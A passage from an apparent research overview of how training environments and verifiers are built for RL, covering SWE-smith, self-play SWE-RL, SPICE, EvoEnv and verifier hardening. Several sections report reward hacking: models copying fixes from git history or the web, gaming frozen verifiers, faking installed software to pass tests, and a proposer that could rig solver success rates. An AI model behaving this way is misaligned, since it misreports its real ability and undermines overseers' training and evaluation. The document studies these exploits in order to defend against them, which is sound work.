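AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in January 2024, got its training data by working backwards in this way. A program drew random geometric figures, and a deduction engine used fixed rules to derive everything it could about each one. For each conclusion, the program traced which parts of the figure the proof had used.

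For example, a figure might contain a triangle with two equal sides, AB and AC, and the midpoint D of the third side. The engine can show that the line AD splits the triangle into two matching halves, so the angles at B and C are equal. Because that conclusion doesn't involve D, the program leaves D out of the problem and makes drawing it a step in the solution. A solver has to think of adding D, which was already in the figure when the program built the problem.

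The method produced about 100 million theorems with proofs, of which roughly 9 million needed an added point or line like this. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. It learned by imitating the proofs, not through RL, but the data shows that a builder with no insight can produce useful training material if it can derive things forwards and check every step.

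### Bugs inserted into working code

In software, the planted answer is code that already works. Most training environments for software repair follow the format of SWE-bench, a benchmark made from bugs that people had reported and fixed on GitHub. Epoch AI explains that each task comes with tests that fail because of the bug and should pass after a repair, plus tests that already pass and should keep passing. The supply of such tasks depends on how fast people fix bugs.

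Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-smith*, removed that limit by introducing bugs into projects whose tests mostly passed. They kept a bug only if it made at least one passing test fail. This produced 50,137 tasks from 128 projects with 20 hours of human work and about $1,360 in computing costs, or less than three cents per task. The startups and vendors that Barber and Denain described mostly charged at least $200 per task.

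Yang and colleagues made the bugs in several ways. To compare the methods, they had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 1,000 tasks from each, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same number of successful attempts from each.

| How the bug arose | Share of candidates that broke a test | Tasks kept | Trained model's score on SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model edited a function to introduce a bug | 56.0% | 17,887 | 5.7% |
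| A model rewrote a function from its description | 35.0% | 4,173 | 8.8% |
| A program made random edits | 40.2% | 15,641 | 8.6% |
| A model undid a real past change | 33.8% | 2,344 | 9.2% |
| Several of these bugs combined | 96.9% | 10,092 | not compared |

Asking a model to write a bug was the most productive of the single methods but gave the worst training data. Asking it to rewrite a function correctly, which sometimes introduced a bug by accident, gave better data, perhaps because these mistakes are more like the ones people make. The scores are uncertain by 1.5 to 1.8 points, so the top three methods are indistinguishable.

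The largest model in the project, with 32 billion parameters, reached 40.2%, then a record for open models. But it learned by copying successful attempts by Claude, which scored 58.2%. The result shows that inserted bugs make useful exercises, but not what happens when a model trains against the tests by RL and becomes more capable than the builder.

### A builder that also chooses the tests

In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025) did use RL, and gave the builder more to do. One 32-billion-parameter model acts as both proposer and solver. The proposer gets a real project with no instructions for testing it. It has to find tests, write a script that runs them, break the code, and then weaken the tests so that they miss the bug. The solver sees the broken code and the test changes in reverse, which show what the code should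 do.

The proposer's work has to pass a series of automatic checks. The tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail on the broken code, and some of the failing ones must pass once weakened. Another check restores each changed file separately and confirms that at least one failing test then passes, so that no file contains a change that the tests miss. The proposer's reward adapts Absolute Zero's, with $s$ again the share of attempts that succeed:

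$$r=\begin{cases}-1 & \text{if a check fails,}\\ -0.8 & \text{if } s=0 \text{ or } s=1,\\ 1-1.8\,s & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A bug that the solver repairs once in eight attempts receives a reward of 0.775. The solver's failed repairs also become new tasks, because each leaves the code broken in a new way and the original code remains a valid answer.

Over 150 training steps, the model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type. Throughout training, it scored higher than a copy trained in the same sandboxes on human-written or human-curated issue descriptions and tests. Both benchmarks describe bugs in ordinary language, which the self-play never did, so the model probably learned something about repairing software and not just patterns in the bugs its proposer created.

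The solver's improvement depended more on the instructions given to the proposer than on the proposer's difficulty reward. When the prompt only asked for bugs, the proposer settled on trivial one-line changes, and the solver improved least. Telling the proposer to delete substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in reversals of real past changes worked best. Replacing the difficulty reward with a plain reward for passing the checks made almost no difference.

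Wei and colleagues also describe how a very capable proposer could stop the solver from learning. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver succeeds about 20% of the time, and a test whose outcome depends on chance could keep the success rate at that level whatever the solver does. Banning randomness isn't enough, because the proposer could make the outcome depend on irrelevant details of the submitted code, or hide a fault in unreadable code. The argument is theoretical, and Wei and colleagues add that even a superintelligent proposer might not find such a strategy if it doesn't understand its own situation. They recommend basing tasks on large amounts of real code and keeping the proposer close to its original instructions. In this scenario, a less capable proposer would be safer.

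### Repairs that satisfy only the tests

Some environments create problems by inserting a bug into working code. Restoring the original code is one correct repair, but there are usually many others. Comparing a submission with the original would reject those, just as accepting only 6+20 as a way to make 26 would reject other correct answers. These environments therefore run tests, which are sound only as far as they cover what the code should do.

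One example is a function that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The working version removes all duplicates, sorts the list and returns the next-to-last item. The builder deletes the step that removes duplicates, and one test, with the list 5, 5, 3, now fails. A successor could make that test pass by discarding just one extra copy of the largest value, but the function would then return 5 instead of 3 for the list 5, 5, 5, 3. Confirming that the tests detect the original bug, as the builder did, doesn't show that they would detect every bad repair.

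The file-by-file check in self-play has a similar gap. If the proposer breaks two functions in one file and the tests cover only one of them, the check still passes, and a repair that fixes only the tested function would pass too.

Real projects have this problem too. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers reviewed repairs by five models and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark's tests. Maintainers can reject a repair for its style, so not every rejection means that a bug remained. Human-made tasks are not a very high standard either, since *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken.

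### Questions from a document the solver cannot see

Outside code and mathematics, a builder can take its answers from a text. *SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) again has one model play both roles. The proposer reads a passage from one of 20,000 web documents and writes a question whose answer appears in it. The solver gets the question without the passage, so the model can set questions that it can't reliably answer as the solver.

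The proposer's reward is highest when half of the solver's eight answers are right. If $v$ is the variance of those results, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, then for a valid question

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(v-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right).$$

Four right answers out of eight earn 1, one earns about 0.37, and none or eight earn about 0.04.

The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on mathematics and general reasoning from 35.8 to 44.9. In the same test, R-Zero, which uses no documents, reached 39.5, and Absolute Zero reached 40.7. In a separate comparison, the method scored 43.9 with documents and 40.7 without them. Liu and colleagues also tried a frozen 32-billion-parameter model as the proposer, which gave 43.0. The much larger proposer was therefore slightly less useful than one that started at the solver's level and adapted as the solver improved.

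One of their examples shows how the question can drift away from the planted answer. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the Sun's distance from Earth, 149,600,000 km. Early in training, the proposer generated a question whose answer was the Moon's diameter. Later it generated one about an imaginary planet whose moon has the same diameter as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The question is how far away the star is, and the planted answer is 149,600,000 km.

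Working it out gives

$$\frac{1{,}391{,}000 \times 374{,}000}{3{,}475} \approx 149{,}708{,}000 \text{ km},$$

so the planted answer is slightly wrong for the question as written. Nobody would notice, because the question is multiple choice and the other options are far off. If the solver had to supply the number and the verifier required an exact match, it would reject the correct calculation. The options also make the question easier to exploit. A model that simply recognises 149.6 million km as the distance from Earth to the Sun can choose correctly without any geometry.

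Liu and colleagues argue that taking answers from documents keeps the answers factually accurate. But even when the document is correct, the proposer can still write a question that the answer doesn't fit. Harder questions put more steps between the passage and the answer, which leaves more room for mistakes.

Wei and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving bug reports out of their software environment, because the quality of free text is hard to check automatically. Yang and colleagues had a model write the reports. In a small comparison, training with these reports worked about as well as training with the original human-written ones, so the reports can be useful without being perfect.

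### Stories written around a formal problem

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies backward construction to planning problems, such as how much of each product a factory should make. The proposer writes a formal problem, with variables, limits and a quantity to maximise or minimise, and a story that describes it. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, computes the best value from the formal problem. The solver is given only the story and must recover the formal problem and write code that solves it. Most of its reward depends on matching Gurobi's value to within 1%.

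Qwen3-8B-Base's average score over six benchmarks rose from 56.2% to 81.6%, close to the 83.9% of the best model trained on data from experts and a stronger AI model. The value Gurobi computes is correct for the formal problem however capable the trained model becomes. The weaknesses are in the story and in comparing only the final value, as two of the published examples show.

In a problem from the first round, product A earns $5 and uses 2 units of material and 4 hours of labour, while product B earns $4 and uses 3 units and 2 hours. The company has 120 units of material and 100 hours. If it can make fractions of a product, the best plan is 7.5 of A and 35 of B, for $177.50. If it can make only whole products, the best plan is 8 of A and 34 of B, for $176. The story doesn't specify whether fractions are allowed. The two values happen to be within 1% of each other, so the verifier accepts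 either, but with smaller quantities it could reject an answer based on a reasonable reading.

A much harder-looking problem from the last round asks how many hackathon projects to allow in each of nine categories at the lowest cost, with three minimum requirements and seven upper limits. None of the upper limits affects the result. The cheapest plan takes one project from the cheapest category in each of three groups, at costs of 2, 3 and 4, for a total of 9. A solver that left out all seven limits would also get 9 and earn the full reward, even though its formal problem was badly wrong. So the verifier is unsound here, although Gurobi worked correctly.

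Jiang and colleagues rely on the proposer's instructions and the solver's attempts to keep each story consistent with its formal problem. The solver failed all eight attempts on 55.7% of the problems that passed the formal check, and the data gate discarded these. This probably removes many stories that leave out a number or contradict the formal version. It also removes sound problems that are too hard for the solver, because they produce the same eight failures. And since one model both writes and reads the stories, it may make the same unstated assumption in both roles, one that no other reader would make.

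### Planted problems and natural ones

A builder that works backwards produces the problems that its method makes easy to produce, which may not be the ones that matter in practice. Jiang and colleagues also trained Gemma4-31B, a larger model from Google, through fifteen rounds of self-play with problems of about ten variables. Its average on the six benchmarks rose from 73.5% to 89.1%, but the training taught it fairly little about large problems. It solved 25 of 213 industrial-scale planning problems, up from 19 before training.

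For software, the evidence is less clear. A model trained on human difficulty ratings scored the *SWE-smith* tasks at 5.3 to 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 9, close to the 5.0 for SWE-bench. But harder tasks were not consistently better training data, so the bugs that a model inserted on request must be weak for another reason, perhaps because they are artificial. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) tries to make bugs less artificial by training a model to insert them, using real repairs in reverse as its examples. Evaluators judged the bugs from its two versions more likely to occur in real development in 55.9% and 61.2% of cases, a modest improvement.

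### Answers left in the sandbox

The verifier for the factoring task needs only the number 2,021,027, so the factors never have to be stored where the successor could find them. In software tasks, the answer is often still in the sandbox. A software project normally keeps a record of every change made to it. SWE-bench tasks restore a project to its state just before a fix, but the sandboxes originally still contained the record of later changes, including the fix. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the same leak later appeared in SWE-Bench Pro.

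Models can learn to use fixes left in the history. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes an experiment in which Qwen3-32B began searching the history during RL training in sandboxes that still had the leak. Xiaomi then removed the leak from its own training sandboxes. *Maco-RL* (2026) found models recovering fixes from the history during training, or copying the missing code from duplicates left elsewhere in the sandbox. The team removed these sources and blocked changes to the test files. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats retrieving a finished solution and searching the history as separate kinds of shortcut, so blocking one may not block the other.

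Partial repairs can leave the leak open for some tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that its setup code had removed later changes from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. After a full clean-up, none of eight models scored higher on the 300 affected tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 points.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a study by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, provides the best evidence on how the leak interacts with capability. Jain deleted the history, blocked most internet access and reran SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages. At maximum effort, Opus 4.6 lost 0.3 points, Opus 4.7 lost 4.3 and Opus 4.8 lost 9.1. These changes cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 from 14.8 points to 6.0. The tasks and tests were the same for all three models, but the verifier was much less sound for the newest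 one.

Capability doesn't fully explain the gaps, since OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller ones and did not show the same rise. Some of the lost points may also reflect legitimate uses of the internet. But Jain had another model review 731 attempts by Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and it classified 63% of the successful ones as having retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The public web was a source in 57% of attempts, compared with 9% for the project's history.

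This is a serious difficulty for inserted bugs because the answer is the original code, which for a public project is on the web. Wei and colleagues deleted the project's version history before the solver started, and blocking internet access prevents the solver from looking the code up online. Neither measure helps if the successor memorized the code during its original training, and a larger model will probably have memorized more of it.

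### Work with no answer to plant

All of these methods need an easy way to turn an answer into a problem, such as multiplying two numbers or breaking a working program. They also need a way to recognise correct answers other than the one they started from. Jiang and colleagues used only problems with linear formulas, partly because existing software solves those exactly and reliably. Extending the method to nonlinear problems, or to planning under uncertainty, would require equally reliable feedback.

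For some questions, such as whether a diet is good for people or whether a new drug works, the builder can't choose the answer first and write the question to match. It could invent a simulated patient who responds to the drug, but the successor would then learn about the simulation rather than about real patients, like the sales agent trained on simulated customers. Wei and colleagues similarly argue that models which practise only with each other have no incentive to keep communicating in ways that people understand.

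In writing tasks, a builder can start from a known answer but has no good way to check alternatives. For example, a builder could take an excellent essay, remove one section and ask the successor to replace it. The task has a solution, but many other sections would do just as well, and nobody can list the conditions that they all meet. The verifier would therefore have to score a submission by how closely it resembles the missing text, and a successor that wrote something better than the original would lose reward for it.

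## EvoEnv, a model that writes reusable environments for itself

Builders that plant an answer or run a program to get one mostly make one problem at a time. In *Learning to Build the Environment*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent describe EvoEnv, a system in which a model instead writes a reusable program that produces any number of problems of one kind and marks the answers. The paper is the clearest statement of the optimistic argument, because the model writes the verifier as well as the problems, for tasks it often gets wrong.

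The argument relies on what Shi and colleagues call *stable solve–verify asymmetry*: a model can often write a program that solves or checks a task it cannot reliably do by reasoning in words. For example, a model may use the standard algorithm to write a correct dozen-line program that finds the shortest route through a network, but make mistakes when it has to carry out the same steps in words for a network of 30 points. For other tasks, such as subset-sum puzzles with a planted answer, the program only has to check answers. In both cases, the solver has to reason in words because it can't run code. The asymmetry should last as the solver improves, because the same program also works for larger networks and longer lists.

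### From a sorting program to a reward

An EvoEnv environment has three parts. The generator $G$ takes a random seed $\sigma$ and a difficulty $\delta$, and returns the data for a problem, $z$, with a reference answer, $a$. The prompt function $\Pi$ turns the data into text. The scorer $S$ compares the solver's response $y$ with the reference answer or checks it against the task's conditions:

$$(z,a)=G(\sigma,\delta), \qquad x=\Pi(z), \qquad R=S(y,z,a).$$

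In the paper's simplest example, the task is to sort a list. At difficulty 5, the generator draws five whole numbers from 0 to 99, say 42, 7, 93, 7 and 18, and uses Python's sorting function to produce the reference answer, 7, 7, 18, 42, 93. The prompt asks the solver to sort the original list. The scorer gives a reward of 1 if the numbers in the response match the reference answer and 0 if they don't. A new seed gives a new list, and a higher difficulty gives a longer one.

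Python's sorting function is correct for lists of any length, so this verifier stays sound however capable the solver becomes. The soundness of an environment that a model has invented depends on whether the code is correct and whether the prompt describes the task that the code grades.

### Admission to the pool

One model acts as both proposer and solver, starting from ten example environments that include sorting, subset sums and finding the critical links in a network. At each training step the proposer writes 128 candidates. Each candidate goes through five automatic checks:

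1. The code is valid Python and has the required parts.
2. It runs with several seeds and difficulties.
3. The same seed always gives the same problem and answer.
4. Different seeds and difficulties give different problems and answers.
5. The scorer rewards the reference answer and rejects altered answers, malformed ones and ones of the wrong type, and the code that reads responses doesn't leak the reference answer.

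These checks can't establish that the program computes what its prompt describes. They can also miss a scorer that accepts some wrong answers. EvoEnv's published subset-sum example correctly limits how often the solver can use each number. A scorer without that limit would probably still pass the fifth check, because altering the planted answer usually changes its total.

The model in training therefore reviews each surviving candidate three times, and a single rejection excludes the candidate. Each review uses the code, a sample problem with its reference answer, the prompt and the scorer's results on some test answers. The solver also attempts eight sample problems, once each, and must solve at least one and fail at least one. Finally, a novelty test compares the candidate's prompt and code with those of earlier environments and rejects the candidate if the combined similarity is 0.80 or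 more.

In the main run, which lasted 100 steps, 840 environments entered the pool. At 128 candidates per step, that is about one in fifteen.

### Why the review doesn't affect the reward

For a candidate that passes all five automatic checks, the proposer's reward is

$$r=\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat a-0.3)^2}{2w^2}\right)+\gamma N.$$

Here $\hat a$ is the share of sample problems that the solver got right, $w$ sets how quickly the reward falls as $\hat a$ moves away from the target of 0.3, and $N$ is one minus the similarity to earlier environments. The weight $\gamma$ varies between 2 and 5, so novelty can count for more than difficulty. For example, an environment with a similarity of 0.5 gets a novelty bonus of 1 to 2.5, while the difficulty term never exceeds 1.

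The review verdict is deliberately left out of the proposer's reward. Including it would train the proposer towards whatever the reviewer approves of, and the proposer might learn to write code that only looks correct more easily than correct code. Leaving it out removes that direct pressure, but some indirect pressure remains. Environments that have left the pool serve as examples for later proposals, so a style that gets past the reviewer can still spread by imitation.

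The proposer has little incentive to get the task right beyond passing the automatic checks, and the difficulty term can even reward a bug. Suppose the solver has mastered a task, but the generator computes the wrong reference answer for 70% of the problems. The solver will then earn the reward on about 30% of them, which is the target. Shi and colleagues argue that the solver test catches faulty environments that the review misses. But it catches only those on which the solver always fails or always succeeds, so it cannot distinguish a partly broken environment from a difficult one.

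*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later system in which a model also writes its own environments, has a partial remedy. The proposer writes a hint for each environment, and part of its reward depends on how much the hint improves the solver's results. A hint about the method should help the solver when the problem is difficult but not when the reference answer is wrong, unless the hint happens to describe the faulty rule.

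### How good the reviews were

Shi and colleagues tested the reviews on 79 environments from earlier training runs, all of which had passed the five automatic checks. As the reference, they used a single review by OpenAI's much stronger GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 found bugs in 35 environments (44%), so the automatic checks alone would have let many faulty environments into training.

The reviewer was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. A single review caught 34% of the buggy environments. Reviewing each environment three times, and rejecting it if any review did, caught 88% of the buggy ones but also rejected five sound ones. Four of the 44 environments that passed were buggy, so the reviews cut the buggy share from 44% to 9%. Three independent reviews that each catch 34% would together catch about 72%, which suggests that part of the 88% is due to luck in a small sample.

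This is good evidence for the generation–verification gap, because a small model needed only repeated attempts to agree with a much stronger one on most verdicts. The small model was good at detecting shortcuts that don't always find the best solution, hard-coded answers and supposed primes that weren't prime. It was worse at detecting errors that involved several parts of the code, such as a condition that the generator used but the prompt never mentioned, which makes the prompt and the verifier describe different tasks.

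If the 9% rate also held in the main run, about 76 of the 840 environments were faulty, plus any with bugs that GPT-5.4 also missed. In that run, the share of candidates passing the self-check and the share passing the review both rose from about 53% to about 74%. If the share passing the review counts only candidates that also passed the self-check, the review rejected almost none of them, whereas in the audit it rejected 35 of 79.

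### Results on three models

The team compared EvoEnv with R-Zero, ordinary RL on the DAPO mathematics questions, and training on *RLVE*, a collection of 400 environments that Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) wrote by hand. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Model | Untrained | R-Zero | DAPO | RLVE | EvoEnv |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
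| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 49.2 | 47.8 | 45.8 | 50.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 72.4 | 71.8 | 64.8 | 69.2 | 74.8 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 71.0 | 69.0 | 63.8 | 69.5 | 73.2 |

EvoEnv was the only method that improved all three models. Shi and colleagues emphasise the result for Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which had already been trained extensively in reasoning. Both fixed sources of problems made this model worse, while EvoEnv raised its average by 2.4 points, with gains of 5.0 on graduate-level science questions and 4.2 on programming. Their explanation is that a fixed set becomes too easy or otherwise unsuitable for a strong model, and more training on it then does harm.

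The gains are modest, and some depend on very few questions. About two-fifths of the 8B model's improvement comes from one competition, AMC 2023, where its score rose from 92.5% to 100%, or three more correct answers out of 40, with one attempt at each question. Liu and colleagues also didn't see the harm from fixed environments when they trained three Qwen models on RLVE for 400 rounds. The models, including an 8-billion-parameter model in thinking mode, gained between 2.8 and 3.9 points. In that study, self-written environments still did better than RLVE on all three models, by 1.6 to 5.3 points.

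During EvoEnv's run on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, the solver's average training score fell from 0.88 to 0.61. Shi and colleagues attribute this to harder environments, although wrong reference answers would also lower the score. But the solver's accuracy on 50 of RLVE's hand-built environments, which it never trained on, rose from 72.4% to 80.4%. The solver was therefore gaining real skill, regardless of how many of its own environments had bugs.

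Both parts of the proposer's reward mattered. On seven benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Thinking gained 2.4 points with the full reward, 0.5 without the rewards for validity and difficulty, and 0.6 without the novelty bonus. The team didn't report a run without the review, so the results don't show how much harm the faulty environments would have done.

### Environments from people and from a stronger model

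RLVE's environments rely on the same asymmetry. In Zeng and colleagues' integration problems, the generator picks a function, differentiates it and gives the solver the derivative to integrate. RLVE also raises an environment's difficulty by one level whenever the solver gets at least 90% of the problems right at the current level. Training this way improved a 1.5-billion-parameter model by an average of 3.37 points, after its developers had already trained it on a large fixed dataset until it stopped improving.

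Before building RLVE's environments by hand, Zeng and colleagues tried having frontier models build them. The models struggled to write unambiguous prompts, reliable problem generators and robust verifiers, and often failed to design tasks that were much easier to check than to solve. EvoEnv's success with a 4-billion-parameter model may be consistent with this, because RLVE needed every environment to be good, whereas EvoEnv can discard most of what the proposer writes and may tolerate some bad environments that remain. EvoEnv's 840 environments fell into only 45 broad types, and 68% involved number theory.

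*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave the builder a smaller role. The team used Z.ai's GLM-4.6 to turn programming-contest problems into 2,739 environments for two much smaller Qwen models. GLM-4.6 wrote the code that generates new inputs, but the answers came from existing solutions to each problem. Several independent solutions had to agree, and the team kept only problems with a single correct output. A malformed input would usually make the solutions disagree, so the verifier's soundness hardly depended on the builder.

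The larger of the two models, with 4 billion parameters, improved from 35.9 to 54.3 on five benchmarks. It reached 52.0 when trained instead on the better of two fixed mathematics datasets. With EvoEnv, its score kept rising for more than 1,000 steps, and using more environments helped. *RLVE* also reports a benefit from using more environments. This is a practical reason to have models build them, since writing 400 environments by hand took considerable expert effort.

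### Can a model game frozen code?

Shi and colleagues argue that the solver can't close the gap by gaming the verifier, "because the verifier is frozen code". Freezing the code prevents the failure that ruined majority voting, but it also preserves every bug. The verifier in Helff and colleagues' train puzzles was a fixed program, and models still learned to submit lists of names. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote such a list as a general rule whose conditions named individual cars. A reviewer could easily mistake it for a real rule.

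Gupta and Joshi note that whether the solver exploits a bug depends on whether it can reach whatever triggers the false reward. EvoEnv gave the solver few chances to do so. It ran for 100 steps, with 64 problems per step and eight attempts at each, for a total of 51,200 rollouts, or about 60 per environment. In the train puzzles, the gap between the two verifiers opened only after about 250 steps. SCALER's longer runs are more reassuring, but its answers didn't come from the builder.

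A bug in a reused environment also has more influence than a bug in a single problem, because the same scorer grades every problem from that environment. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied this in *Wrong the Same Way* by training a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems. For each problem, the verifier accepted the correct product and one wrong answer. Before training, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When every problem had its own wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5% after training. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share averaged 16% after training, and true accuracy was 84% instead of 97%. One bad run out of ten accounts for much of that average, but at the next higher learning rate the shared wrong answer became more common in all ten runs.

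In these experiments, the model becomes more likely to give a kind of wrong answer when other problems accept it, and less likely when they reject it. A bug that the builder repeats, such as a lenient way of reading answers, is therefore more dangerous than an isolated one. EvoEnv is somewhat exposed to this risk because all its environments descend from the same ten examples, and retired environments become examples for new ones.

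The low target for the solver's success rate may make it easier for exploits to spread. In a simplified version of Li and colleagues' theory, a shared wrong answer spreads if the fraction of problems accepting it exceeds the overall pass rate. Difficult problems are more informative, but they lower the pass rate, so an exploit can spread with fewer faulty environments.

### Exploits that work only some of the time

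Removing environments that the solver always passes gets rid of some bugs. EvoEnv rejects these environments at the start, and SCALER sets an environment aside after five steps at maximum difficulty, but may bring it back later. An exploit that always works would probably trigger either rule, but one that works half the time makes the environment appear suitably difficult.

One of EvoEnv's ten original examples has this weakness. Two players take turns subtracting multiples of the smaller of two numbers from the larger, and the solver has to say who wins with perfect play. The first player wins whenever the larger number is more than about 1.618 times the smaller. If the generator draws both numbers evenly from the same range, always naming the first player is right about 62% of the time. The solver can then earn rewards without working anything out, even though the code has no bug. That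 guess would pass EvoEnv's test of eight sample problems about 98% of the time, and its accuracy would stay below the 90% that RLVE requires before raising the difficulty.

SCALER checks for this by generating many problems at the same difficulty and rejecting the environment if too many have the same answer. It also tells the builder to avoid inputs for which the answer is nearly always "no solution". EvoEnv's fourth check requires only that answers vary.

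EvoEnv retires an environment after five rounds of use, whether or not the solver has mastered it. This limits how long the solver can practise any one exploit, but a similar exploit could still work in the next environment. The subtraction game could also stay in use longer than most environments, because at least a fifth of the active pool must be original.

### A builder that improves with its solver

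In EvoEnv, the same model builds and solves the environments, so the builder never falls far behind the solver. Apart from the original ten, the solver faces only environments that the model wrote recently. Training also improves the model as a builder. The share of candidate environments that passed the final validation stage rose from 42% in the first ten steps to 63% in the last ten. This suggests that the process could be repeated without a growing gap between builder and solver, as long as the model's skill at writing verifiers keeps up with its skill at finding their flaws.

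*SPADE* shows that other things matter besides the builder's own ability. Its 30-billion-parameter model started with an average of 50.2 on eight benchmarks. Training on a fixed pool of environments written by the much stronger GPT-5.5 raised this to 53.0, while training on its own environments raised it to 58.3. The comparison favours the self-written environments because only they adapted to the solver. When the same model had neither training as a builder nor a memory of its earlier environments, it wrote environments that lowered its average to 40.5. With both but no outside documents to draw on, it wrote the same maze task 41 times in a row.

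None of these systems had a weak builder write verifiers for a much stronger successor. SCALER's builder was stronger than its solvers, people wrote RLVE's environments, and in EvoEnv and *SPADE* the builder and solver shared the same weights. A direct test would keep the environments that EvoEnv's 4-billion-parameter model wrote and train a far more capable model on them. The stronger model would gain nothing by looking for a flaw in the sorting task, but it would be much more likely than the original model to find the flaws in the faulty environments that got past three reviews.

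## Weaker models repairing verifiers against stronger ones

EvoEnv's verifiers never checked the work of a model more capable than the one that wrote them. The most direct test of that situation so far is *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* by Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote RLVE. They had weaker models find and repair flaws in existing verifiers, then asked stronger models to cheat. The tasks run at a command line, where a model can install software, edit files and run programs. This gives it many more ways to interfere with a verifier than a solver that only submits text has.

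### Exploits in 409 of 1,860 tasks

The project began with an audit of existing tasks. Three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, attempted each of 1,860 tasks with instructions to pass the verifier without doing the work and without access to its code. The models sometimes solved the task honestly anyway, so another model reviewed every attempt that passed and classified 75% of them as exploits. At least one exploit was found in 409 tasks (22%). The team checked the first 49 of these tasks by hand and found no false alarms. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal et al., 2026) presents the attacks as a dataset and reports more than 40,000 attempts in the first stage, or about 21 per task.

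Most of the tasks (1,376) come from SETA, a collection that language models generate from programming forums and similar sources. The rest come from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work (233 tasks), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (89), Terminal-Bench-Pro (200) and OpenThoughts-TB-dev (70). These four collections overlap and contain 484 distinct tasks in total.

The team has published three counts of the exploitable tasks. Bercovich and colleagues gave the first in April 2026. The second, from June, is in an earlier version of *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026). Zeng and colleagues gave the third in October.

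| Count | SETA (1,376 tasks) | Other collections (484 tasks) | Terminal-Bench 2.0 alone (89 tasks) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | 241 (18%) | 90 (19%) | 14 (16%) |
| June | 238 (17%) | 85 (18%) | 13 (15%) |
| October | 238 (17%) | 171 (35%) | 47 (53%) |

On the October count, the generated tasks were about half as likely to have an exploit as the others, but the earlier counts showed no real difference. All three papers report the same 3,632 successful exploits, so the change probably comes from how the team matched exploits to tasks, not from new attacks. The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that the generated tasks were no easier to exploit than the rest. That isn't a high standard, since the next release of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of the 89 tasks after community review, according to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), though some of those revisions may have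 been unrelated to exploits.

SETA's own checks do little to prevent exploits. *SETA* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the pipeline behind a later set of 4,567 tasks, all generated with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent turns a source into a draft, and another writes the sandbox, the instructions, a reference solution and the tests. The tests must fail on an untouched sandbox and pass once the reference solution has run. Because the same agent writes the solution and the tests, both can rely on an assumption missing from the instructions. A third agent therefore reviews tasks on which every attempt failed, and it discarded 94. This review catches tests that reject good work, but it would miss an exploitable task, because some attempts pass.

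Small models can still learn from such tasks. After training on 560 of them, Qwen3-8B's average score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 3.1% to 10.7%. But the model that built the tasks was far more capable than Qwen3-8B.

The most common kind of exploit, in 2,243 of the 3,632 cases, was a program that passed the tests but contained no real logic. In 428 cases the attacker replaced or altered software on the machine. Many tasks had more than one weakness. One SETA task requires a virtual display with three screen resolutions, and attackers faked the software package, the running process or the tool that reports the resolutions. Blocking one of these exploits leaves the other two available, so a single repair is often not enough.

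### Separating, attacking and repairing

Zeng and colleagues call the repair process *hardening*. It starts by moving the verifier out of the model's reach. A program runs the reference solution in a disposable sandbox and records which files the solution changes. The verifier then runs in a fresh sandbox that receives only the files on a list based on that record. If a model replaces a system program in its workspace, the replacement doesn't affect the verifier unless that file is on the list. The first version of the list is broad and usually includes the whole working folder.

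Next, a weaker model gets the task, the list and the verifier's code, and has three attempts per round to find an exploit. When an attempt succeeds and a judge confirms the exploit, the same model, in a different role, proposes a repair to the sandbox, the verifier or the list.

A repair has to pass three checks before it takes effect:

1. A reviewer model confirms that it doesn't weaken the tests, hide them or change what counts as finishing the task.
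2. Every honest solution collected so far still passes.
3. A fresh copy of the weaker model, given only the original instructions, solves the task.

If a repair fails, the repairer is told why and can try again. The next round's attacks target the repaired version. The process ends after 15 rounds, or earlier if at least one repair has succeeded and all three attacks on the current version fail.

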